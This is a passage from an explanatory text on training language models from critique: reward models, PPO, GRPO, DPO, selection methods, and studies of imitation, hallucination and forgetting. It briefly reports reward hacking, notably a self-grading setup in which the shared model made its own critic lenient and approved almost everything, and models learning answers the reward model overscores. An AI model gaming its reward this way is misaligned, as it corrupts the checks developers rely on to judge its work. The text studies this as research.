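Even when judging requirements one at a time, both critics passed more than a quarter of those that an answer had failed. The acceptance rates for whole answers are low partly because a critic may consider criteria that the program doesn't check. For example, a model might list *1984* when asked for two science fiction books. The program checks only that there are two items and the right closing phrase, but a critic may object that the book is political fiction.

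Leniency is a much more serious problem when the critic and the model being trained share the same weights, because each update can then raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the critic more lenient. When Dash and colleagues tried this without safeguards, the critic drifted towards approving almost everything, and the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. Lee and colleagues avoided this risk because their critic, which began as a copy of the model, stayed fixed during training. But a fixed critic doesn't guarantee progress. When Dash and colleagues used the unchanged starting model as the critic, the trained model scored 73.83%, no better than before.

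To stabilise self-grading, the researchers kept training the shared model as a critic on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers. They also took several votes on each item and penalised "yes" votes on answers that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.02% after 100 steps.

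## Turning critique into changes in the model

Once critics have judged a set of answers, a developer has three main ways to train on the judgements. The best known is to train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. A developer can also sample many answers, keep the ones the critic rates highest, and train on those as demonstrations.

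### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that a critic prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), as for a labeller with a reliability of 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that the critic will choose A 73.1% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the critic's actual choice. It is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the critic chose A and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the critic chose B.

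Labels that contradict the reward model's prediction also change the scores more. The slope of the loss equals the probability the formula gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.269 if the critic chose A and 0.731 if the critic chose B. Choosing B therefore changes the two scores about 2.7 times as much as choosing A.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the last token into a single number, the score. Training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. No label compares a poem with a solution to a maths problem, so a poem that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily a better answer than a solution that scores 0.7.

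The formula also leaves out how strongly the critic preferred one answer. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the reward model's scores. In an example from Lambert's textbook, the critic rated one answer 5 and the other 2, so the margin is 3. With reward model scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the margin raises the loss from 0.313 to −ln σ(1 − 3) = 2.127, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at larger scale.

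Some preferences don't fit on a single scale. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three people who each rank three answers consistently. From best to worst, their rankings are C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this circle. The formula's best fit scores all three answers equally and predicts 50% for every pair, although the preferred answer in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. A method called Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by training a model to predict the winner of each pair, then looking for a language model whose answers no rival can beat on average. On a summarisation task, its summaries won 59.8% of comparisons with those of a model trained by ordinary RLHF, but the method has to solve a harder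 optimisation problem.

For maths and other reasoning tasks, developers sometimes train reward models on single answers instead of pairs. An *outcome reward model* predicts, at every token, whether the solution will end in the right answer. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning as correct, neutral or wrong, so it can locate a mistake. To train one, somebody has to label the steps.

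### The objective and its ideal solution

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise the average score less the KL penalty:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where β sets the price of moving away. (It is unrelated to the β that measures a labeller's reliability.)

If a developer could set the probability of every answer freely, there would be an exact solution. The best new probability of answer y to prompt x is

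p_new(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, write the objective for a single answer as r − β ln(p_new / p_ref). Maximising its average is the same as minimising the average of ln(p_new / p_ref) − r/β. This expression equals the logarithm of p_new divided by the right-hand side of the formula, minus ln Z. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm becomes the KL divergence between the new model and the formula, and ln Z doesn't depend on the new model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is the one that matches the formula.

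Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Probability of answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Probability of answer C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, the three old probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing by their sum, 2.154, gives the new probabilities. C has the highest reward, but B is still slightly more likely because the reference model gave B three times as often as C. Halving β doubles the exponents and makes C the most likely. The average reward rises by about half, while the KL divergence more than triples.

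Doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving β, so a value of β that works well with one reward model may be much too low or too high for another.

No one can calculate Z for real answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵¹ possible ten-token answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this calculation by sampling some answers and adjusting the model a little at a time.

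### One PPO update

The simplest method, called REINFORCE, samples an answer and then raises its probability in proportion to its reward. If every reward is positive, this makes bad answers more likely too, though less strongly than good ones, and the result depends heavily on which answers were sampled. Developers reduce this noise by subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward. The difference is called the *advantage*. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

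PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, learns its baseline and limits how far each update can push. One round works like this:

1. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The program compares the token probabilities with the reference model's and subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
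3. Another model, the *value model*, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward that followed and this estimate gives the token's advantage.
4. The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It stops pushing a token once its probability has moved by a set proportion, such as 20%.
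5. The value model trains on the same answers to improve its estimates.

The program typically takes one to four training steps on a batch before the model writes new answers.

The limit in step 4 is called *clipping*. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the token's own updates stop raising that probability once it passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, they stop lowering it once it falls below 0.08. Clipping doesn't apply when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so later updates can still correct it. Updates for other tokens can still move the probability past these limits.

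Implementation details matter more here than in instruction tuning. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's value model from the reward model, while other developers have used the instruction-tuned model. Developers also usually cap the length of answers, which cuts some off before they finish, and a reward model trained only on finished answers may score these unpredictably. Lambert recommends scoring only answers that reach their end marker and giving the rest a fixed penalty.

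### What GRPO changes

PPO needs four large models: the one being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

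Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times, and a checker gives 1 to the single correct answer and 0 to the others. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the problem affects the update only through the KL penalty, if there is one.

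The scores can come from a reward model or a mechanical check. In the standard version, each answer gets one score and all its tokens get the same advantage, so training makes a good step in a failed solution less likely along with the rest. PPO's value model can in principle distinguish good steps from bad ones, though Lambert notes that researchers have no settled way to train one well from a language model.

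Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The division triples the size of the update when one answer in eight is correct, but only doubles it when four are. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. This removes the distortion but also gives less weight to hard problems that the model has just begun to solve, which may be the most useful ones.

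Standard GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so it penalizes each token of a 100-token wrong answer ten times as heavily as each token of an equally wrong 1,000-token answer. This can teach a model to make its wrong answers longer. Some developers instead average over all the tokens in the batch, or divide each answer's total loss by a fixed maximum length.

Other variants simplify PPO further or adapt it to larger models. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group and drops PPO's clipping. Zeng and colleagues report the argument that updates in language-model training aren't noisy enough to need clipping. In very large models, the probability of a single token can change so much between updates that clipping removes it from training. If that token began a rare but important reasoning step, the model may never learn to take that step. To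 avoid this, GSPO clips whole answers instead of tokens, and CISPO limits the weight of each token's update without cutting it to zero.

### Answers the model almost never gives

In the ideal solution, a high enough reward can make a very unlikely answer common. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 samples, and its reward is 5 points higher than every other answer's. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 69%.

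Training on samples is unlikely to get there, because the critic can only reward an answer that the model has written. The table shows the chance that an answer will turn up at least once:

| How often the model gives the answer | In 8 samples | In 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| Once in 100 | 7.7% | 47% |
| Once in 20 | 34% | 96% |

A developer would have to sample about 6,900 answers to that prompt to have an even chance of seeing the rarest of these answers once. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts. If each prompt had an excellent answer this rare, and the model answered each prompt once, the reward model would score about three such answers.

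Sampling a rare answer once doesn't help much either. If the answer is rare because of its first token, PPO with a 20% limit stops raising the probability once it has gone from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.2 in 10,000. Reaching one in ten takes about 38 increases of 20%, and at first each one requires sampling the answer again by chance.

This is the main way the critique stage depends on instruction tuning. If a few hundred demonstrations raise the frequency of an answer from one in 10,000 to one in 20, a reward that the model almost never received can occur in most large groups of sampled answers. Anthropic kept the supervised half of Constitutional AI for a similar reason. The calculation is too pessimistic, though, because it treats each answer as separate. When the critic rewards a partial success on one prompt, the change in shared parameters may make full success more likely on others, and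 a model can sometimes gradually learn to give an answer it would never have reached by chance.

### DPO: using the solution backwards

Rafailov and colleagues, who published DPO in 2023, used the ideal solution in reverse. The formula gives the best language model for any reward. If a language model is already the best one for some reward, its probabilities should therefore reveal what that reward is. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

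r(x, y) = β ln [p_new(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The term with Z still can't be calculated, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the reward of one answer is subtracted from that of another answer to the same prompt. In the three-answer example with β = 1, C's probability has grown by a factor of 3.43 and B's by a factor of 1.26. The logarithms of these factors are 1.23 and 0.23, and their difference is 1, the same as the difference between the two rewards.

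The Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing except this difference. Putting it in gives the DPO loss for a pair with a chosen and a rejected answer:

L = −ln σ( β ln [p_new(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)] − β ln [p_new(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)] )

The language model now also serves as the reward model. The reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began. Training requires only preference pairs and a reference model, and the language model doesn't have to generate text during it.

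At the start, the new model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Each update adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The adjustment is smaller for pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin.

### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. Suppose β = 0.1 and training halves the probability of the chosen answer and divides the rejected answer's probability by 100. The gap is then ln 0.5 − ln 0.01 = 3.91, and the loss falls from 0.693 to −ln σ(0.391) = 0.517. The loss would be the same if training had doubled the chosen answer's probability and divided the rejected answer's by 25.

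According to Lambert, DPO commonly lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, which he calls *preference displacement*. The update for each pair does push the chosen answer up, but the same parameters produce both answers, which often have similar wording. Pushing the rejected answer down hard therefore probably lowers the chosen one too.

The lost probability has to go to other answers, and DPO's loss doesn't depend on which ones. Zeng and colleagues show this with a toy case from an earlier study. The reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C. The only preference label says that A is better than B. DPO's loss is lowest when B has a probability of zero, however the rest is divided, so a model that gives C 90% of the time does as well as one that always gives A. The explicit KL penalty in reinforcement learning would rule this out,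 because the reference model never gives C. The case is extreme, since a real language model gives every answer some probability, but the weakness is real when the preference pairs cover only a small part of what the model might write.

A developer can detect displacement by recording the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately during training. The loss and the share of correctly ordered pairs can both look fine while the chosen answers become less likely. Reading samples also helps, because a drop in the probability of the dataset's exact words may be harmless if the model has switched to equally good wording.

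Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss. ORPO adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen answer, much as instruction tuning does, and needs no reference model. SimPO averages the log-probabilities over each answer's length. Conservative DPO allows for a proportion of wrong labels, and IPO keeps the model from widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers without limit when the labels are unanimous. Online DPO has the current model write new pairs of answers during training and a critic label them, which addresses poor coverage more directly but is more complicated than standard DPO.

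### Keeping the best answers and imitating them

Selection followed by supervised training is usually called *rejection sampling*. The model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. A reward model or other critic scores them, and the model trains on the best ones with the same loss function it would use for demonstrations. Meta used this method for Llama 2's chat models, as did several other well-known projects, but Lambert describes it as one of the least documented methods in common use.

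Much of the improvement comes from the sampling. With 16 samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one comes from the top tenth of what the model can produce. If the critic can spot it, the model trains on an answer well above its own average that no person had to write. But an answer the model produces once in 10,000 tries would appear in a set of 30 samples only 0.3% of the time, so selection is as dependent on the starting model as reinforcement learning is.

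The developer also has to decide how to select. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Best for this prompt | Among the best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

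Taking the five highest-scoring answers overall selects two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. This method compares scores across prompts, but Bradley–Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt, so a 0.7 on one prompt may not be better than a 0.6 on another. Choosing the best answer for each prompt is safer with a reward model trained this way, although the best answer to a hard prompt may still be bad.

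Lambert's accompanying exercises include a control in which the developer trains a second model on answers picked at random from the same samples. If the model trained on the top-scoring answers does no better than the second, the reward model isn't contributing anything, and any improvement over the starting model comes from the extra training alone.

Selection trains the model only on the answers judged best, so it doesn't directly discourage common mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO both lower the probability of badly judged answers. A developer can also skip the training and select the best of several answers each time someone uses the model. This *best-of-N sampling* leaves the model unchanged but multiplies the computation needed for every reply.

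### Cost, stability and data

| | PPO | GRPO | DPO | Selection, then imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models needed during training | Four | Three, or two with a mechanical check | Two, or one if reference probabilities are stored | One at a time |
| New answers from the model | Throughout training | Throughout, several per prompt | None | One large batch before training |
| Data | Preference pairs and further prompts | The same, or prompts with checkable answers | Preference pairs | Prompts and a way to score answers |
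| Common problems | Poor value estimates, cut-off answers | Groups with identical scores, bias from length | Falling probability of chosen answers, poor coverage | No direct push away from mistakes |

DPO is the easiest to run because its data stay fixed. The reference model's probabilities for those data don't change either, so the program can calculate them once and store them, which cuts peak memory by about half. Training then resembles instruction tuning, and a developer can quickly try different datasets or values of β. In reinforcement learning, the data change as the model changes, which keeps the critique relevant to what the model now writes. But the model can also learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly.

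DPO's pairs can come from many sources, and developers have changed their minds about which are best. When the Allen Institute for AI released its Tülu 3 models in November 2024, the accepted view was that some of the answers in the pairs should come from the model being trained. In 2025, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 independently used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to write the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one to write the rejected answers. This approach is based on delta learning, the theory that the contrast within each pair matters more than which models wrote the answers.

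Direct comparisons tend to favour reinforcement learning slightly. In one that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 compared answers on Anthropic's dialogue data and rated the PPO model's answer better in 42% of cases and the DPO model's better in 30%, with ties in the other 28%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a language model, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a 12-point lead with a model as judge. Lambert is more cautious. He writes that DPO finishes "a hair behind" in controlled comparisons, but that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. He advises most people to begin with DPO on model-labelled pairs.

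### When each method should do better

DPO's loss comes from the same solution that reinforcement learning aims at, yet the two methods can give different results. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, trace the difference to an assumption in the derivation that holds only if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the ideal solution. They worked out what happens when one or both models cannot do this, first assuming unlimited data and perfect training. In the table, "RLHF" means a reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

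| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the ideal solution** | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either may do better |

The language model may be more limited than the reward model, for example when a developer can afford to train only a small one. The reward model can still learn the true reward, since judging an answer may be simpler than writing one, and reinforcement learning then finds the best language model available. DPO instead selects the language model whose probabilities best fit the preference labels. When no available model fits them perfectly, the closest fit may not give the best answers. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO does strictly worse than reinforcement learning, and show that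 online DPO doesn't close the gap, even with a sampling method designed to help it.

If the reward model is too weak, it loses information from the labels, and reinforcement learning can't recover it. DPO avoids this loss by learning from the labels directly. InstructGPT's reward model may have been too weak, since it had 6 billion parameters and the largest InstructGPT language model had 175 billion, but scoring an answer may take far fewer parameters than writing one.

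When both models have exactly matching limitations, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the separate reward model or the reward implied by DPO's probabilities is more accurate. A developer could roughly estimate which is more accurate by checking how often each orders held-out pairs correctly, though Lee and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that check alone.

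With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both models are strong enough. Shi and colleagues consider a reward that could depend on d features of an answer but depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. Training a reward model to use only a small set of relevant features can reduce its error to roughly k ln d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the error is about 69/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO, ignoring constants.

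Learning a reward first has less of an advantage than these numbers suggest. Searching for the best small set of features is impractical when there are many, and the error bound for the usual practical substitute shrinks only with the square root of k ln d / n. Real reward models are also neural networks trained without any explicit search for a few relevant features. The result proves that learning a reward first can reduce the data needed when the true reward is simple, but only experiments can show how much it saves for a given assistant.

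## What critique can teach that examples do not

A teacher writes demonstrations without seeing how the model would have answered. If the teacher knows more than the model, training pushes the model to write as though it knew what the teacher knows. In the critique stage, the model usually writes the answers itself, and a human or an AI judges them. When this stage succeeds where demonstrations fail, the cause could be the judgement or the use of the model's own answers, which researchers call *on-policy* training.

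### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Vicuna's developers, for instance, claimed 90% of its quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitations. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They used this data to tune a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

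About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of exam knowledge (MMLU), facts (Natural Questions) and programming (HumanEval), the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Training on more ChatGPT answers didn't raise these scores, and the workers' ratings soon levelled off. Using a larger base model improved both the test scores and the ratings.

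One published answer shows how ratings and tests could disagree. The question was how actor-critic methods, which learn to estimate future reward, improve on REINFORCE. The imitation model's answer copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. But it contained the false claim that REINFORCE keeps a separate estimator for each action. REINFORCE has no such estimator. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can judge little except the layout and the confident tone.

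Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten real ones. Tuning a LLaMA model on these examples made it considerably better at such questions, and its accuracy quickly approached ChatGPT's.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take an enormous and far more varied set of demonstrations, and that developers would do better to improve their base models. Developers have since improved their base models and also built large, varied collections of demonstrations, such as Olmo 3's. Imitating another model on a narrow task also still works. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-5's solutions to 1,800 chemistry problems, and its accuracy on new problems rose from 34.3% to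 61.8%.

So the 2023 result doesn't rule out that imitation can pass on skill. But developers can treat ratings that rise while scores on checkable tasks stay flat as a warning sign. LIMA's good ratings from crowd workers are open to the same doubt. A critique stage that relied on the same workers probably wouldn't have fixed the fault, because they would have rewarded the same confident errors.

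### Facts the base model doesn't know

Several researchers had suspected that demonstrations containing unfamiliar facts teach a model to make things up. A model trained to give answers it has no basis for may learn to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with factual questions that the model had to answer from memory.

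The researchers first tested what PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples, and for each set they took one answer without randomness and 16 with it. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model guessed Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the listed answer, Hubbard County. The researchers divided the known facts by whether the model's answers without randomness were always, sometimes or never correct.

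They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. As it memorised the rest, it began to get other facts wrong.

A simple formula described the pattern well:

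accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the dataset that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

It explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy. If half the dataset is known and half unknown, a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6% (36.9 + 3.65). Once it has learned the unknown ones too, it should score 36.4%. The same pattern appeared, with smaller effects, on types of question that weren't in the training data.

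The damage was worst when the model trained only on unknown facts. In the table, "best point" means training stopped when accuracy on the development questions peaked.

| Facts in the training data | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Facts the base model always got right, best point | The same facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
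| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only with random sampling | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 training passes over facts it hadn't known, the model gave wrong answers about nearly half of the facts it had known best. It had memorised every training example, but answered only 3.2% of the test questions about other unknown facts correctly. That is unsurprising, since learning where one town is doesn't reveal where another is. Perhaps less obviously, the best training data were facts that the model knew but didn't always recall.

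A developer can stop training early or filter out the unknown examples. Stopping early left those examples almost harmless, and filtering them out made long training much safer without reducing accuracy. Both results come from short factual answers, so the right number of training passes may be different for ordinary demonstrations.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later findings on how the errors arise. After a model is trained on answers containing new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the names in those answers, even in unrelated contexts. When a tuned model can't answer a question, its reply resembles those it was trained to give to other questions it couldn't answer. This second finding suggests that demonstrations could also teach a model to say it doesn't know, if the developer knows which questions to pair with that reply.

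A critic has an advantage here because it sees the model's answer and can mark down a wrong guess. But it has to notice the error, and InstructGPT invented more facts after its critique stage than with instruction tuning alone. A developer can also get much of the benefit without a critic by sampling the model's answers first, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and writing demonstrations that fit what the model knows. Critique of other models' answers may again train the model on facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO may also introduce new facts, though they didn't test this.

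### A detour that adds no information

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training a reward model first should work better than training the language model directly on the preference pairs. The reward model's scores are computed from the pairs, so they can't contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lack. New answers from the language model can't add any either, because no person has judged them. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, the extra step can't add information and may lose some.

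Their main theorem sharpens the puzzle by giving a condition under which reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied answers produces the same language model as fitting one directly to the pairs. A language model can serve as a reward model if its score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. The condition is that the available reward models can express these scores and no others. The reward model that best fits the pairs then matches the log-probabilities of some language model. Reinforcement learning with the bonus looks for a language model whose probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so it finds that same language model.

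The theorem holds for any number of pairs, but it assumes perfect optimisation. A second version includes a reference model and leads to DPO's solution if the language model can represent that solution. Shi and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion for models with exactly matching limitations.

In practice, training a reward model first helps. Swamy and colleagues used human comparisons to train models from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. In the *offline* version, they ran DPO directly on the human pairs. In the *online* version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs from the same starting checkpoint. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the language model on the best and worst. All other settings were the same. With GPT-4o as judge, online training raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points more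 than offline training, and the gap stayed about as large when they used only a fraction of the pairs. An online round also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, with no new human labels.

### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap before offering their own.

Perhaps feedback on a model's own answers is more useful. One objection is that this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so it's unclear what the new answers contribute. But this objection only concerns information, and new answers could still help an imperfect training procedure use the same information better.

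They tested one version of that idea. If redundant examples make the search for a good model easier, more should help further. They added prompts from the demonstrations and nearly tripled the online training data, but the win rate barely changed.

The gap could also arise because offline training is worse at keeping the model near the reference model. However, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap in earlier studies. The gap also remained in the summarisation experiments, where both versions used the same method to stay close to the reference model.

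Reward models might also benefit more from varied data than language models do. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so the researchers made a narrower dataset in which one instruction-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. An online round still improved the model already trained with DPO.

The last explanation was that reward models are better at judging unfamiliar answers, and here the researchers did find a difference. An ordinary reward model was best at picking good summaries from a new set, followed by a language model trained to act as its own reward model, then DPO's implied reward. But the three ranked in the same order on held-out pairs of the familiar kind. Reward models therefore seem to judge new answers better because they learn the original preferences better. This does not explain why they learn them better from the same data.

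The researchers accept that they can't conclusively rule out any of the five explanations, but they claim that these can't account for the whole gap.

### Judging can be easier to learn than writing

Their explanation is that many tasks have a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that the rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than the rule for producing one. A reward model scores a finished summary and may need to check only a few things, such as whether it covers the main point. DPO has to score the summary using the probability of each word, and the right probability for a word depends on all the ways the summary could continue after it.

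Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from limited data when simple rules fit. If this holds for the reward model, training it first narrows the problem to simple ideas of what makes a good summary. Reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that do well by one of those ideas, whereas offline training searches among all language models. Shi and colleagues give a formal example of this advantage, in which the reward depends on only a few features.

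Some of the evidence is indirect. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the language model, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries doesn't take much capacity.

Swamy and colleagues also tried to remove the gap between judging and writing, which should remove online training's advantage if their explanation is right. First they cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one was about as simple as judging one. Online training improved the offline model's win rate by about one point at most. Then they made judging harder by replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference. To judge by this score, a model would need to know the reference summary for each post,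 and a model that knew it could write it out. Online training gave no improvement. An extra pass of offline DPO did raise the score slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

Both results match the prediction, but other things changed too. Two-word summaries can't differ as much in quality, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences instead of people. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model couldn't know the reference summaries for new posts, so it probably scored summaries inaccurately. Any theory in which the benefit depends on a good reward model would predict the same failure. The explanation is plausible, and two attempts to refute it have failed, but only on one task with fairly small models. It also predicts that online training should have a larger advantage on long tasks that need planning, which the researchers left for others to test.

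### Forgetting under each kind of training

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already has, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under supervised training and under reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

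Such a comparison depends heavily on training settings, since a model forgets little if it is barely trained. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks stayed almost the same as the new skill improved. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task only when old abilities got worse, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss.

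Researchers looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. Developers can track it without testing every old ability. The researchers calculated it using samples from the starting model, whereas the usual KL penalty uses samples from the model being trained.

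The strongest evidence comes from a toy problem in which a small network learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. It answered by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even one. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate task, recognising clothing, while changes in its weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%, a weaker but still strong relationship.

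The toy problem also shows that two networks can both always be correct but differ in how far they have moved from the original network. Suppose the network sees a 4 and initially gives "9" a probability of 0.6, "2" a probability of 0.3 and "4" a probability of 0.1. Rewarding any even answer, while keeping the ratio between "2" and "4" the same, gives "2" a probability of 0.75 and "4" a probability of 0.25. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Learning from a teacher who always writes "4" raises the probability of "4" to 1, for a larger divergence of −ln 0.1, or 2.30.

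Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. Supervised training instead ends at whatever solution the teacher's examples demonstrate. To check that forgetting depends on where training ends and not on the algorithm, they worked out the set of correct labels for the digits that was closest to the starting model and used supervised training on those. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

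In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training, the model writes its own answers and learns from wrong ones as well as right ones. These two differences could explain the result. The researchers tested all four combinations on the chemistry questions.

| | Trains on correct answers only | Also trains against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
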